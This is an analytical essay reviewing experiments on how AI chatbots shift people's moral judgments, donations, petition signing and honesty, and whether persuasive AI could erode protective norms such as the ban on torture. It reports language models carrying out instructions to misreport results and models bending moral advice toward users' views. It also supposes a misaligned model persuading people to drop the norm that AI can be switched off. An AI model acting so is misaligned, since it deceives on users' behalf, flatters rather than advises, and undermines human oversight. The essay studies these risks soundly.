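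The other participants had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll. About half were honest when they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from. When they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy, though any other setting counted as cheating, however slight. The results were similar in a second experiment where people could choose whether to delegate.

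Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "report a 6 when I roll a 2", so she can cheat and still think of herself as honest. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who had to spell out the lie were also less honest than those who reported for themselves, a result the researchers had not expected.

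Delegation differs from argument because nobody gives the person a reason to lie. She may think lying is just as wrong as before, so a survey of her moral views could miss the change in her behavior. Making people more resistant to persuasion wouldn't prevent that change, but a machine that required them to give explicit instructions might.

A machine can also increase dishonesty by following instructions to cheat. When people wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether they were instructing a machine or another person. But across this task and one about evading tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Those models are now old, and explicit bans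 on misreporting reduced their compliance.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In the last of their contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, 1,528 had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 had one with one of 18 professional canvassers. The other 341 had a non-political conversation. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

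Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

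The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Most people already believe it is good to help children, so the AI probably didn't have to change anyone's moral views. It only had to convince them that a few pence would do some good, or perhaps just keep them thinking about the subject for ten minutes.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. We would expect a lasting effect if people had come to see giving as a duty.

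### Acting without a change of view

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer gap between judgment and conduct. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where support for the petitions' aims rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

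How much a chatbot changed people's views was only weakly related to how many people it got to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change views but the worst of the eight at producing signatures (16.2 points). Combining all the strategies, which included helping people plan how they would act and asking for small commitments before larger ones, produced the most signatures (23.7 points).

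The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight also increased signing by fairly similar amounts, which leaves little variation to explain. And comparing chatbots can't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

An exploratory analysis suggests an explanation. The chatbots mainly changed the views of people who had not supported the petition and the behavior of people who had. A chatbot can get someone who has favored nuclear disarmament for years, but never signed anything, to sign without changing her opinion. A study that measured only opinions would not detect this effect.

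### Written arguments for charity

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also be willing to give up money to save a child far away. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues tested a version of this argument on 975 Americans who had a chance of winning $100 (*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, 2020). People who read it pledged an average of $41.83 of the prize, compared with $35.66 among those who read no appeal. An emotional appeal with a photograph of a child in need raised the average to $45.51, but the difference between the two appeals was not statistically significant.

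The evidence for the argument's effect is weak. The effect was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .036), and a rough 95% interval for the difference in pledges runs from just below zero to about $13. People who read the argument rated their moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty about the same as the control group did. If the argument did increase pledges, it may have done so by reminding people of a duty they already accepted.

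Other arguments have had mixed results. In the four experiments in *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), stories about a child helped by donations consistently raised giving, by about $1 out of a possible $10, but only some of the arguments did. Schwitzgebel recalls in Nautilus that he and his colleagues had several times failed to write an argument that worked. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* describes a larger search, in which researchers collected 90 arguments and tested five especially promising ones on 2,161 people. Those five raised donations by about $1. Since the researchers chose them for their promise, an ordinary argument would probably do worse.

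In one of the 90 arguments, Lindauer and Singer point out that $25 can save a child in a poor country from going blind, and ask readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight. Like the pond argument, it relies on a value that nearly every reader already holds and extends that value to a stranger.

### Meat purchases after a philosophy class

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer tested whether moral argument could change what people buy with their own money. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in a group for 50 minutes. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

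Before the class, 52% of the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99 included meat. Afterwards, 45% did, while the charity group's share stayed at 52%. According to UC Riverside (2020), 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

These figures could mean that 14% of students changed their minds and stopped buying meat altogether, since 14% of 52 is about 7. They could equally mean that many students cut back a little, including some who already thought eating meat was wrong. Linking each student's opinions before and after the class to their receipts would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

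In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer found a similar result with 730 students, half of whom also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Together, the two studies are good evidence that moral instruction can change a habit. But the researchers chose the topic partly because people change their minds about it fairly easily. The students also discussed the question with classmates, who may have put pressure on them, so a chatbot making the same argument might have less effect.

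### Whether self-interest is easier to argue for

An argument might change people's conduct most easily when it justifies self-interest, because people welcome an excuse to do what they already want. Or it might do so most easily when it appeals to a norm they already accept, because they then have to give up only money or convenience.

The die-roll experiment seems to favour the first idea, while the donations and petitions seem to favour the second. Converting the effects to a common scale does not settle which is right. Advice to lie shifted reports by about 0.4 standard deviations and Singer's argument shifted pledges by about 0.2, which suggests that self-interest is easier to argue for. But Claude moved donations by 21% of the available money, while GPT-J's advice to lie moved reports by 12% of the possible range. This second comparison is weak evidence about self-interest, because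 Claude is a much more capable model and had a whole conversation in which to persuade people.

Both ideas could be partly right. An appeal to an accepted norm may work mainly on people who agree with the norm but have not yet acted on it. Many people are in that position when the norm is helping children in poverty. Few are in the die-roll task, because most people who care about honesty have already told the truth, and those who still lie have presumably thought of the norm and set it aside. They also learn nothing new from advice to be honest, whereas a donor may not know what £1 can buy.

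To test this, researchers would need a task in which people can move equally far in both directions. They could give each participant £10 to split with a charity, chosen so that people who get no advice give about £5. The same chatbot would then try to persuade some participants to keep more and others to give more, while a control group discussed something else. If the true effects were 0.4 standard deviations in one direction and 0.2 in the other, the experiment would need about 3,100 people, half of them in the control group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

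The researchers would also have to separate self-interest from the appeal to an accepted norm, because an argument for keeping the money can appeal to a norm too. The chatbot might say that most people keep it, which is only an excuse, or that parents should put their own children first, which many people sincerely believe. Arguments for giving could start from a norm the participant had endorsed a week earlier or from one she had not. Before dividing the money, half the participants could rate how much a person ought to give, and the other half could do so afterwards. Comparing the two groups would show whether answering the moral question changes the decision. Giving participants another £10 to divide a month later would show whether the effect of the arguments had lasted.

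## What moved, what held, and what predicts the difference

People shifted somewhat toward the AI's position on nearly every question tested so far, from whether to push a man off a footbridge to how to split a £1 bonus with a charity. The table compares the main experiments and lists the immediate change in each study's own units.

| Judgment | Immediate change | Last measured | Control group | Conduct measured |
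|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley dilemmas (Tamura and colleagues) | 32% (switch) and 37% (footbridge) reversed | Same session | No | No |
| Twenty dilemmas about harm (Lyu and colleagues) | D up 0.77 or U up 0.67 standard deviations | 2 weeks | Yes, but not at follow-up | No |
| Everyday wrongs (Teng and colleagues) | 1.25 points stricter or 0.39 more lenient, out of 9 | 2 weeks | Small talk, about other acts | No |
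| Self-interest against helping others (Landes and colleagues) | 24 points out of 100 between opposite kinds of advice | Same session | No | No |
| Kidney sales (Sheen) | About 0.6 points out of 9 | 18 weeks | Yes | No |
| American presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | 1 month | Rival's chatbot | No |
| British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 13 to 14 points out of 100 | 5 to 10 months | Yes | No |
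| Basic income, one open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 standard deviations | Same session | Yes | No |
| Transgender rights (Crabtree and colleagues) | About 0.1 standard deviations | 1 week | Yes | Stated willingness only |
| Honesty about a die roll (Leib and colleagues) | Reports up by 0.61, on a scale from 1 to 6 | Same session | Yes | Yes |
| Giving to charity (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21 pence out of £1 | 4.5 months | Yes | Yes |

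After more than a month, only the effect on British policy views was still detectable against a control group, and it had fallen to 1.9 points.

### Why the rows cannot be ranked

It would be natural to read the table as a league table of moral firmness, but the units alone rule that out. Converting everything to Cohen's d helps less than one might hope, because researchers calculate d in two ways. A between-person d divides a shift by how widely people's opinions differ from one another. A within-person d divides it by how widely people's changes differ. If opinions are equally spread before and after the conversation, and r is the correlation between each person's two answers, then:

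within-person d = between-person d ÷ √(2 × (1 − r))

The two kinds of d are equal when r is 0.5. Sheen's figures imply an r of about 0.85, which makes the within-person d nearly twice as large. Steady answers therefore inflate the within-person d, even though they might be a sign of a firm attitude. The size of d also depends on the outcome measured. From the same set of conversations, Teng and colleagues report an immediate d of 0.18 for their overall index of persuasion and 1.58 for the shift towards strictness.

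The studies also used very different chatbots. The advice about die rolls came from GPT-J and ran to 100 words at most, while donors spent about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. A chatbot may also argue some positions better than others. In the voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), models persuaded people most when their instructions matched the models' own leanings. So listeners may hold firm against torture only because the model argued for it badly.

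Differences in persistence are just as hard to interpret. Lyu's participants kept 72% to 81% of their change after two weeks, Lin's kept about a third after a month, and Hackenburg's kept about 15% after five to ten months. Because the follow-ups came at different times, ordinary fading would produce this pattern even if changes in dilemma judgments lasted no longer than changes in political ones.

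*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness was almost zero (g = 0.02, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09; g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). But the results varied a lot, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the comparisons, not chance.

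Hölbling and colleagues explained most of the variation with a model that combined the topic, the AI and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. That model is too weak to rely on because it fits five coefficients to 12 data points. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than GPT-4, which suggests it is fitting noise, as the researchers themselves warn.

The meta-analysis doesn't show which norms are firm, either. A difference of zero means AI and humans were equally persuasive, whether they both moved people a long way or not at all. The studies covered politics, health, propaganda and quiz questions, but no moral dilemmas. The search also ended in May 2025, and the average is out of date for conversations with frontier models. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI was more persuasive than every group of humans they tested. Its lead ranged from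 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies, so the size of the lead still depended a good deal on the topic.

### The type of norm

Comparisons within a single experiment avoid most of these problems, because the chatbot, the scale and the length of contact stay the same. These comparisons give little support to the idea that the type of norm determines how far people's views shift. ChatGPT reversed about as many judgments in the footbridge dilemma as in the switch dilemma, and Sheen's chatbots moved opinion as far on kidney sales as on free trade.

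So constraints don't always resist argument. Lyu's outcome chatbot almost certainly led people to approve of more sacrifices, and most of Krügel's participants who read advice to push the man agreed with it.

Chatbots can also move partisans. Lin's chatbots won some support from the other side's voters, and PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people moved towards a biased model's views whatever their initial partisanship. The shifts in candidate support were small, though, and few voters switched sides.

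The best evidence that sacred values can yield to argument comes from research that didn't involve AI. Baron and Leshner's participants dropped some absolute refusals after thinking of benefits that might justify the act, though most of their exceptions traded one sacred value for another. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can persuade someone to give up a sacred value for money.

Party loyalty might still matter, since Lin's team moved American voters much further on psychedelics than on presidential candidates. But familiarity could explain that gap just as well.

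### Strength and familiarity

Several results, such as Tamura's link between difficulty and reversals, fit the idea that weak or unfamiliar attitudes are easier to move. In Hackenburg's policy conversations, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest and concerns AI's advantage over humans, not its total effect.

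Confidence only partly protects people from being persuaded by AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), chatbots argued for either the true or the false answer to factual questions. In the first trials, people were 90% confident on average before the conversation, yet the chatbots succeeded 82% of the time when they argued for the true answer and 60% when they argued for the false one. In the final trials, where average confidence was only 47%, the rates were 81% and 78%.

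Confident people were therefore somewhat harder to talk into a falsehood, but most of them still gave way. Whether the chatbot's claim was true mattered more when people were confident, perhaps because they knew something they could check its argument against. It is unclear what people could check a moral argument against, since someone who is certain that pushing the man is wrong can't look up the answer.

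Familiarity doesn't always predict the result, either. Kidney sales were probably the less familiar of Sheen's two topics, but people's views on them were no easier to change. The experiments mostly tested weaker attitudes, so they can't show how hard very firm ones are to change.

### Moral conviction

Of the predictors, moral conviction has the strongest reputation but the least direct evidence from AI experiments. According to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), people see their moral convictions as objectively and universally true, and these attitudes are "comparatively immune to authority or peer influence". A strong preference about taxes may have neither property if the person doesn't hold it as a moral conviction.

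*Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) tested whether conviction helps opponents of torture resist a majority that supports it. Other psychologists have cited the study both as evidence that moral convictions withstand a majority and as evidence that group pressure can shift moral opinions. Both readings could be right if the majority moved people on average but had less effect on those with the strongest convictions.

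Resisting a majority is different from resisting an argument. If conviction mainly protects people from authority and peers, it should help most against deference. That could matter a lot with chatbots, because Landes and colleagues found that adding good reasons to a recommendation did not detectably increase its effect. Someone with a strong conviction might ignore the recommendation but still be open to a good reason.

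Whether a moral conviction gives way probably depends partly on the kind of reason offered. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, concludes that moral convictions resist cost-benefit analysis. But *Moralizing Consent* cites research in which moral messages were especially persuasive to people who already saw the issue as a moral one. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* applied a similar idea to the 2016 American election, with messages for conservatives that opposed Trump on grounds of loyalty and messages for liberals that opposed Clinton on grounds of fairness.

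The clearest example comes from the peace-deal experiments by Ginges and colleagues, where offers of money made moral absolutists angrier, while a symbolic concession from the other side softened them. On this evidence, conviction may be a better predictor of which appeals will work than of whether any will.

None of the main results in the table compares people with strong and weak moral conviction, so this is still a guess when it comes to chatbots. People's moral convictions may also depend on others more than they realise. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* reports that when people think others agree with them on a moral issue, they become more confident and more inclined to see their view as objective fact.

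### How much rests on facts

A judgment that rests on a factual belief, like Dana's view of the minimum wage, can change while the person's values stay the same. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. Counting only the accurate claims lowered this to 75%. So information seems to matter for policy views even when it is false.

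In *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action*, people explaining their views on torture relied more on whether it works than on whether it is wrong in itself. Believing that it works also strongly predicted support for it, even after the researchers controlled for other traits linked to support. Someone who opposes torture only because she thinks it produces false confessions could change her mind if a chatbot convinced her otherwise.

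But factual beliefs can also be hard to change. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022) reports two survey experiments with American adults, the great majority of whom did not accept the argument that torture doesn't work. Someone who wanted to defend torture would not need to convince people that it works if they already think so.

Facts alone can't explain why people changed their answers. The trolley dilemmas stipulate that either one person or five will die, which leaves little to dispute, and people still changed their answers to them. Lyu's controlled experiment provides stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

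Strength and familiarity have the best support of the four predictors, followed by how much a judgment rests on facts. These two predictors are hard to separate, because people who know little about an issue also have the most to learn from a chatbot. The type of norm explains surprisingly little in the few direct comparisons.

### Resistance and lack of testing

To show that a judgment holds, someone has to argue against it competently and find that people barely move, and few results come close to that. None of the 19 students who heard Royzman's counterargument about Julie and Mark changed their minds, but with so few people the true rate of change could be as high as about one in six. The weak effect of outcome-based advice in Wolff's sacrificial dilemmas is probably the best sign of resistance, but the advice was brief.

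There are no results for most of the firmest norms. Researchers have usually chosen topics on which people could change their minds. That is sensible for studying how persuasion works, but it makes people look more persuadable than they would on a random sample of their moral views.

Ethical concerns narrow the choice further, because few researchers would want to make participants more favorable to slavery. The survey experiments on torture used arguments against it, and Lyu's chatbots were not designed to defend it.

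More than half of Americans supported torturing suspected terrorists when Aramovich and colleagues wrote, so the ban on torture isn't a good example of a norm that everyone accepts. The ban on slavery is much closer to one, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a chatbot argues against it. The footbridge dilemma is a poor substitute, because some people approve of pushing the man before they hear any argument, and even those who disapprove can see that five lives are at stake.

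## Whether persuasive AI could wear down protective norms

Without experiments on the firmest norms, such as the ban on slavery, the fear that AI could weaken them rests on indirect evidence. The argument behind it has five steps:

1. Protective norms depend partly on many people's moral intuitions.
2. AI argument can shift those intuitions.
3. Something pushes the shifts steadily in one direction. It could be a malicious user, a commercial incentive, a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) or a default view that millions of users hear from the same model.
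4. The shifts add up faster than laws, institutions and counterarguments can restore the norm.
5. The weakened norm contributes to a catastrophe.

An early version of this worry concerned persuasion tools that would take a conclusion and a target audience and return the most convincing arguments they could find. Human moral judgment may have weak spots like those of image-recognition software, which can misread a picture after a tiny change. If so, a powerful enough search could find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. People have some protection because intuition and reasoning can check each other, and an argument for something monstrous tends to make people suspicious. But intuition and reasoning can also fail together, as they seem to when people join cults.

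Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warn that if AI systems became more persuasive than almost any human, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the systems, or on what the systems have an incentive to make people believe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a broader danger that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

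### How far norms depend on ordinary people

Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. If enough guards refuse to torture prisoners, an order to torture them achieves little, so it matters what guards think is wrong.

This protection has often failed. As Kulveit and colleagues note, societies have revoked rights and committed genocide after changing radically within a few years, and they did so without AI.

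The protection a norm provides also weakens as machines take over work that people could refuse to do. A government with automated guards and surveillance would not have to convince anyone that torture is acceptable. The norm against torture could stop protecting people while everyone still believed in it, and no persuasion experiment would detect the change. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't depend on AI changing anyone's moral views, although such changes could speed it up.

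The second step of the argument has good support for many moral judgments but almost none for the firmest ones.

### What could push in one direction

Malicious users are the most obvious candidates for using AI to wear down protective norms. Burtell and Woodside list several advantages AI would give them: it can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it never tires, and it can talk to millions of people at once. Limits on who may use a model don't help much once someone has published or stolen it, because models are easy to copy.

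Commercial incentives last longer than most propaganda campaigns, but they seldom reward persuading people to accept torture. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for long conversations. By their own count, its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with 9 in text chats between people. Such a company benefits from an agreeable chatbot, but has no reason to make users tolerate the killing of civilians. Commercial pressure would mainly threaten norms that cost someone money, such as the ban on child labour.

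A misaligned model might try to weaken any norm that limited it, such as the view that people should be able to switch AI systems off. Persuasion experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would do this, because researchers chose the chatbot's position in nearly all of them.

If a popular model leans slightly towards one kind of answer, it nudges all of its users in the same direction, even if no one has bad intentions.

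### Which way models lean

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the switch and footbridge dilemmas to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. The second was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Each model answered each dilemma 1,000 times:

| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
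| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini did so in 60% of the cases it answered. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that models with stronger logical abilities may be more likely to accept utilitarian reasoning. They also worry that people trust the ChatGPT brand and won't notice when a new version gives different moral advice.

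Two models and two dilemmas can't show a general trend. The researchers used only one wording for each dilemma, and they also asked how many people would die, which may have drawn attention to the numbers. For a default to wear down a norm over several years, successive versions would have to lean the same way, but the two models, which OpenAI released four months apart, mostly gave opposite advice on the footbridge dilemma.

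In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios from earlier research with Iranian participants, including one about torturing a criminal to find abducted children. Both models favored the rule in some scenarios and the better outcome in others, with no consistent lean toward either. But with so few scenarios, the study could easily have missed a modest lean.

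### How far models give way to the user

A model may also adjust its moral advice to suit the person asking. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In some conversations, the simulated user said early on what they thought they should do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated every model's final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

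Advice from GPT and the two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude's advice did not move significantly. The averages are small, but in individual cases the advice moved by as much as 1.5 points. The models were also more likely to offer justifications for what the user already wanted to do.

When users presented the arguments for and against an action in separate messages, the models also gave more weight to the later one. Across all the conversations, reversing the order flipped the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. So the advice a person gets may depend partly on which argument they mention last, which would make any shared default less consistent.

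In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) pressured nine models without giving them arguments, telling them only that experts or most people favoured a particular answer to a moral question. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o. Under the strongest pressure, models that had given the benchmark's answer abandoned it 37.1% of the time, and models that had given the other answer switched to the benchmark's 36.8% of the time. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure.

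That conclusion goes too far, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark on 50.3% of two-choice questions, about what chance would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "right" and "wrong" answers differ only in their label, and pressure should overturn both equally often. How often each model yielded is more informative. Pressure away from the benchmark's answer changed about 10% of one model's answers and 68% of another's.

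A model that gives way to its users pushes each person further the way they already lean. Where nearly everyone accepts a norm, it will mostly repeat that norm back to them. The danger is that it will encourage the few who are tempted to break the norm. A police officer who wants to beat a confession out of a suspect might hear objections from a colleague but find an agreeable chatbot easier to persuade.

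### Who hands over moral judgment

A default view would most influence people who let a chatbot decide moral questions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how common this is. The study used automated classifiers to analyze about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

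They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgments, a conversation counted as mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion, moderate if Claude became the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically handed moral judgment over, for example by saying "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary:

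| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases, in which someone systematically hands over their moral judgment to a chatbot, are rare. But if they made up 1 in 2,100 conversations, 100 million conversations a day would include about 48,000 of them.

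The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they received, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed them. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common in that sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

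Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and of distorted action in 0.018%, often when a user sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. They found no cases for value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The method relied mostly on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed would probably see nothing to regret. Anthropic's summary also mentions apparent cases among the conversations that users had rated.

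The study is better evidence about deference than about protective norms. Most of the moral verdicts were about how the user or someone in their life had behaved, such as whether a partner was manipulative. The researchers measured how much people relied on Claude, but did not test whether its verdicts leaned towards rules or outcomes. They also filtered out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so people looking for a justification to hurt someone may be missing from the data.

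### Whether the shifts would add up

Even a steady push would achieve little if each shift faded before the next one arrived. In Hackenburg's policy experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation moves them 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives from each month to the next. The total just after a conversation then levels off at:

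13 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points

If the conversations stop, nearly all of the shift in opinion disappears within six months. On these assumptions, someone would have to keep persuading people to maintain it.

But the change in opinion may not fade at a constant rate. If it shrank by 60% every month, about 0.1 of the original 13 points would remain after five months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points left after five to ten months in a later experiment. A small part of the change may be permanent. If each new conversation added another 1.9 lasting points, ten would add 19. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would have to repeat open conversations about the same moral question over many months, and nobody has run one.

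Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change and leave less time for what they call cultural "antibodies" to develop. People took decades to learn to be wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. This is plausible for scams and fake videos but less clear for the ban on torture, because people have heard arguments for torture for centuries and already know the replies.

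Regulation could help to some extent. Burtell and Woodside consider banning persuasive AI, labelling AI systems, requiring them to be truthful and making companies liable for harm, and conclude that none of these would be a complete solution. Labels did not prevent persuasion in Lin's experiments, where voters knew that an AI would try to change their minds. A truthfulness rule would prohibit an invented statistic about how often torture works, but not the claim that five lives matter more than one person's rights, because that is not a statement of fact.

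Slow institutions are a better defence. Changing a constitution or leaving a treaty usually takes longer than a typical persuasive effect lasts, so support for a norm may recover before anyone can act on the dip. Slow institutions offer less protection when the persuasion comes just before a referendum or a military order.

### Many people slightly, or a few people completely

A persuasive AI could make millions of people slightly more tolerant of something terrible, or it could concentrate on a few people with the power to order it, such as generals, ministers and prison governors. It would not matter if the effect on those few faded in a month, because they would already have given the order.

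How dangerous this is depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of persuading any one of ten commanders to attack a city, and that each decides independently. If a single commander can order the attack, the chance that at least one gives way is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If all ten must agree, the chance is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The real chance would be much higher, because commanders talk to each other and might hear the same argument. But the comparison shows why shared authority protects a norm even when individuals can be persuaded. A state loses that protection when it replaces soldiers who could refuse with machines that obey.

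There is little direct evidence about people in such posts. The closest comes from the exercise with military cadets, who on the whole protected civilians more at the end than at the start. Real officials can also consult lawyers and colleagues. However, a determined persuader could look for the official most likely to give way, and no experiment with randomly assigned participants would reveal that risk.

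A weakened norm would rarely cause a catastrophe by itself, since someone would still need the weapons or the power to do harm. But it could remove an obstacle, for example if soldiers carried out an order they would once have refused. *Risks from AI persuasion* leaves open whether persuasion is a separate threat or just one factor in how the world might change. It suggests that the bigger danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people are still not wise enough about philosophical questions to handle powerful persuasion. An AI that does exactly what its user wants could then help that user spread a cruel ideology.

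### Reasons a norm might hold

Opposing arguments may cancel out, but only if both sides have similar resources and reach the same people. If one chatbot argues for torture, another can argue against it, and anyone can ask the same model for the other side. Burtell and Woodside, however, expect persuasive power to shift towards those with the most money, data and AI expertise.

Persuasive AI could weaken a protective norm even if it pushed people equally in both directions. Suppose willingness to take part in torture follows a bell curve, and only the 2.3% of people more than two standard deviations above the average would do it. If chatbots then shift people's willingness at random, with a spread of half a standard deviation, the average stays the same but the curve widens. The threshold is now only 2 ÷ √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.79 new standard deviations above the average, and 3.7% of people are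 beyond it. Average willingness may therefore be the wrong measure for a norm that a small minority can break.

Persuasion also depends on how often a subject comes up. Covert arguments had almost no effect in Velez's experiment, partly because the subject seldom came up. Few people ask a chatbot whether torture is wrong, but people do ask whether they are treating their partner badly, so AI is more likely to influence norms of everyday conduct first. That could change in a war or after a terrorist attack, when many people would ask about torture at once.

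Punishment also helps sustain norms. A guard convinced that torture is right may still refrain for fear of prison. That deterrent gives a norm time to recover, but it depends on police, prosecutors and jurors who are willing to enforce the law. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even basic state functions depend heavily on voluntary compliance. People also conform to what they believe others think. Burtell and Woodside warn that AI-run fake accounts could make a fringe view look popular far more cheaply than human propagandists can. People might then stop following a norm that most of them still privately accepted.

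AI could also strengthen norms, as Lyu's rule-based chatbot did by strengthening people's rule-based inclinations. Some models already seem cautious. In Tennant's dilemmas about risky actions by AI agents, Claude hardly changed its advice when the user gave a new reason to act, but it responded to new reasons not to act. If models shared this caution, they might reinforce a rule against harming people, but they might also discourage someone from acting to stop an atrocity, when the protective norm requires action.

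### The moral progress objection

The most difficult objection is that some norms deserve to be worn down, such as the one against interracial marriage that many white Americans accepted in the 1950s. A critic might have told them that disgust is not a reason, that theirs came from their upbringing, and that they should think about the people their rule was hurting. Someone defending torture today could say the same about the feeling that torture is wrong, and point to the people a bomb might hurt if torture is ruled out.

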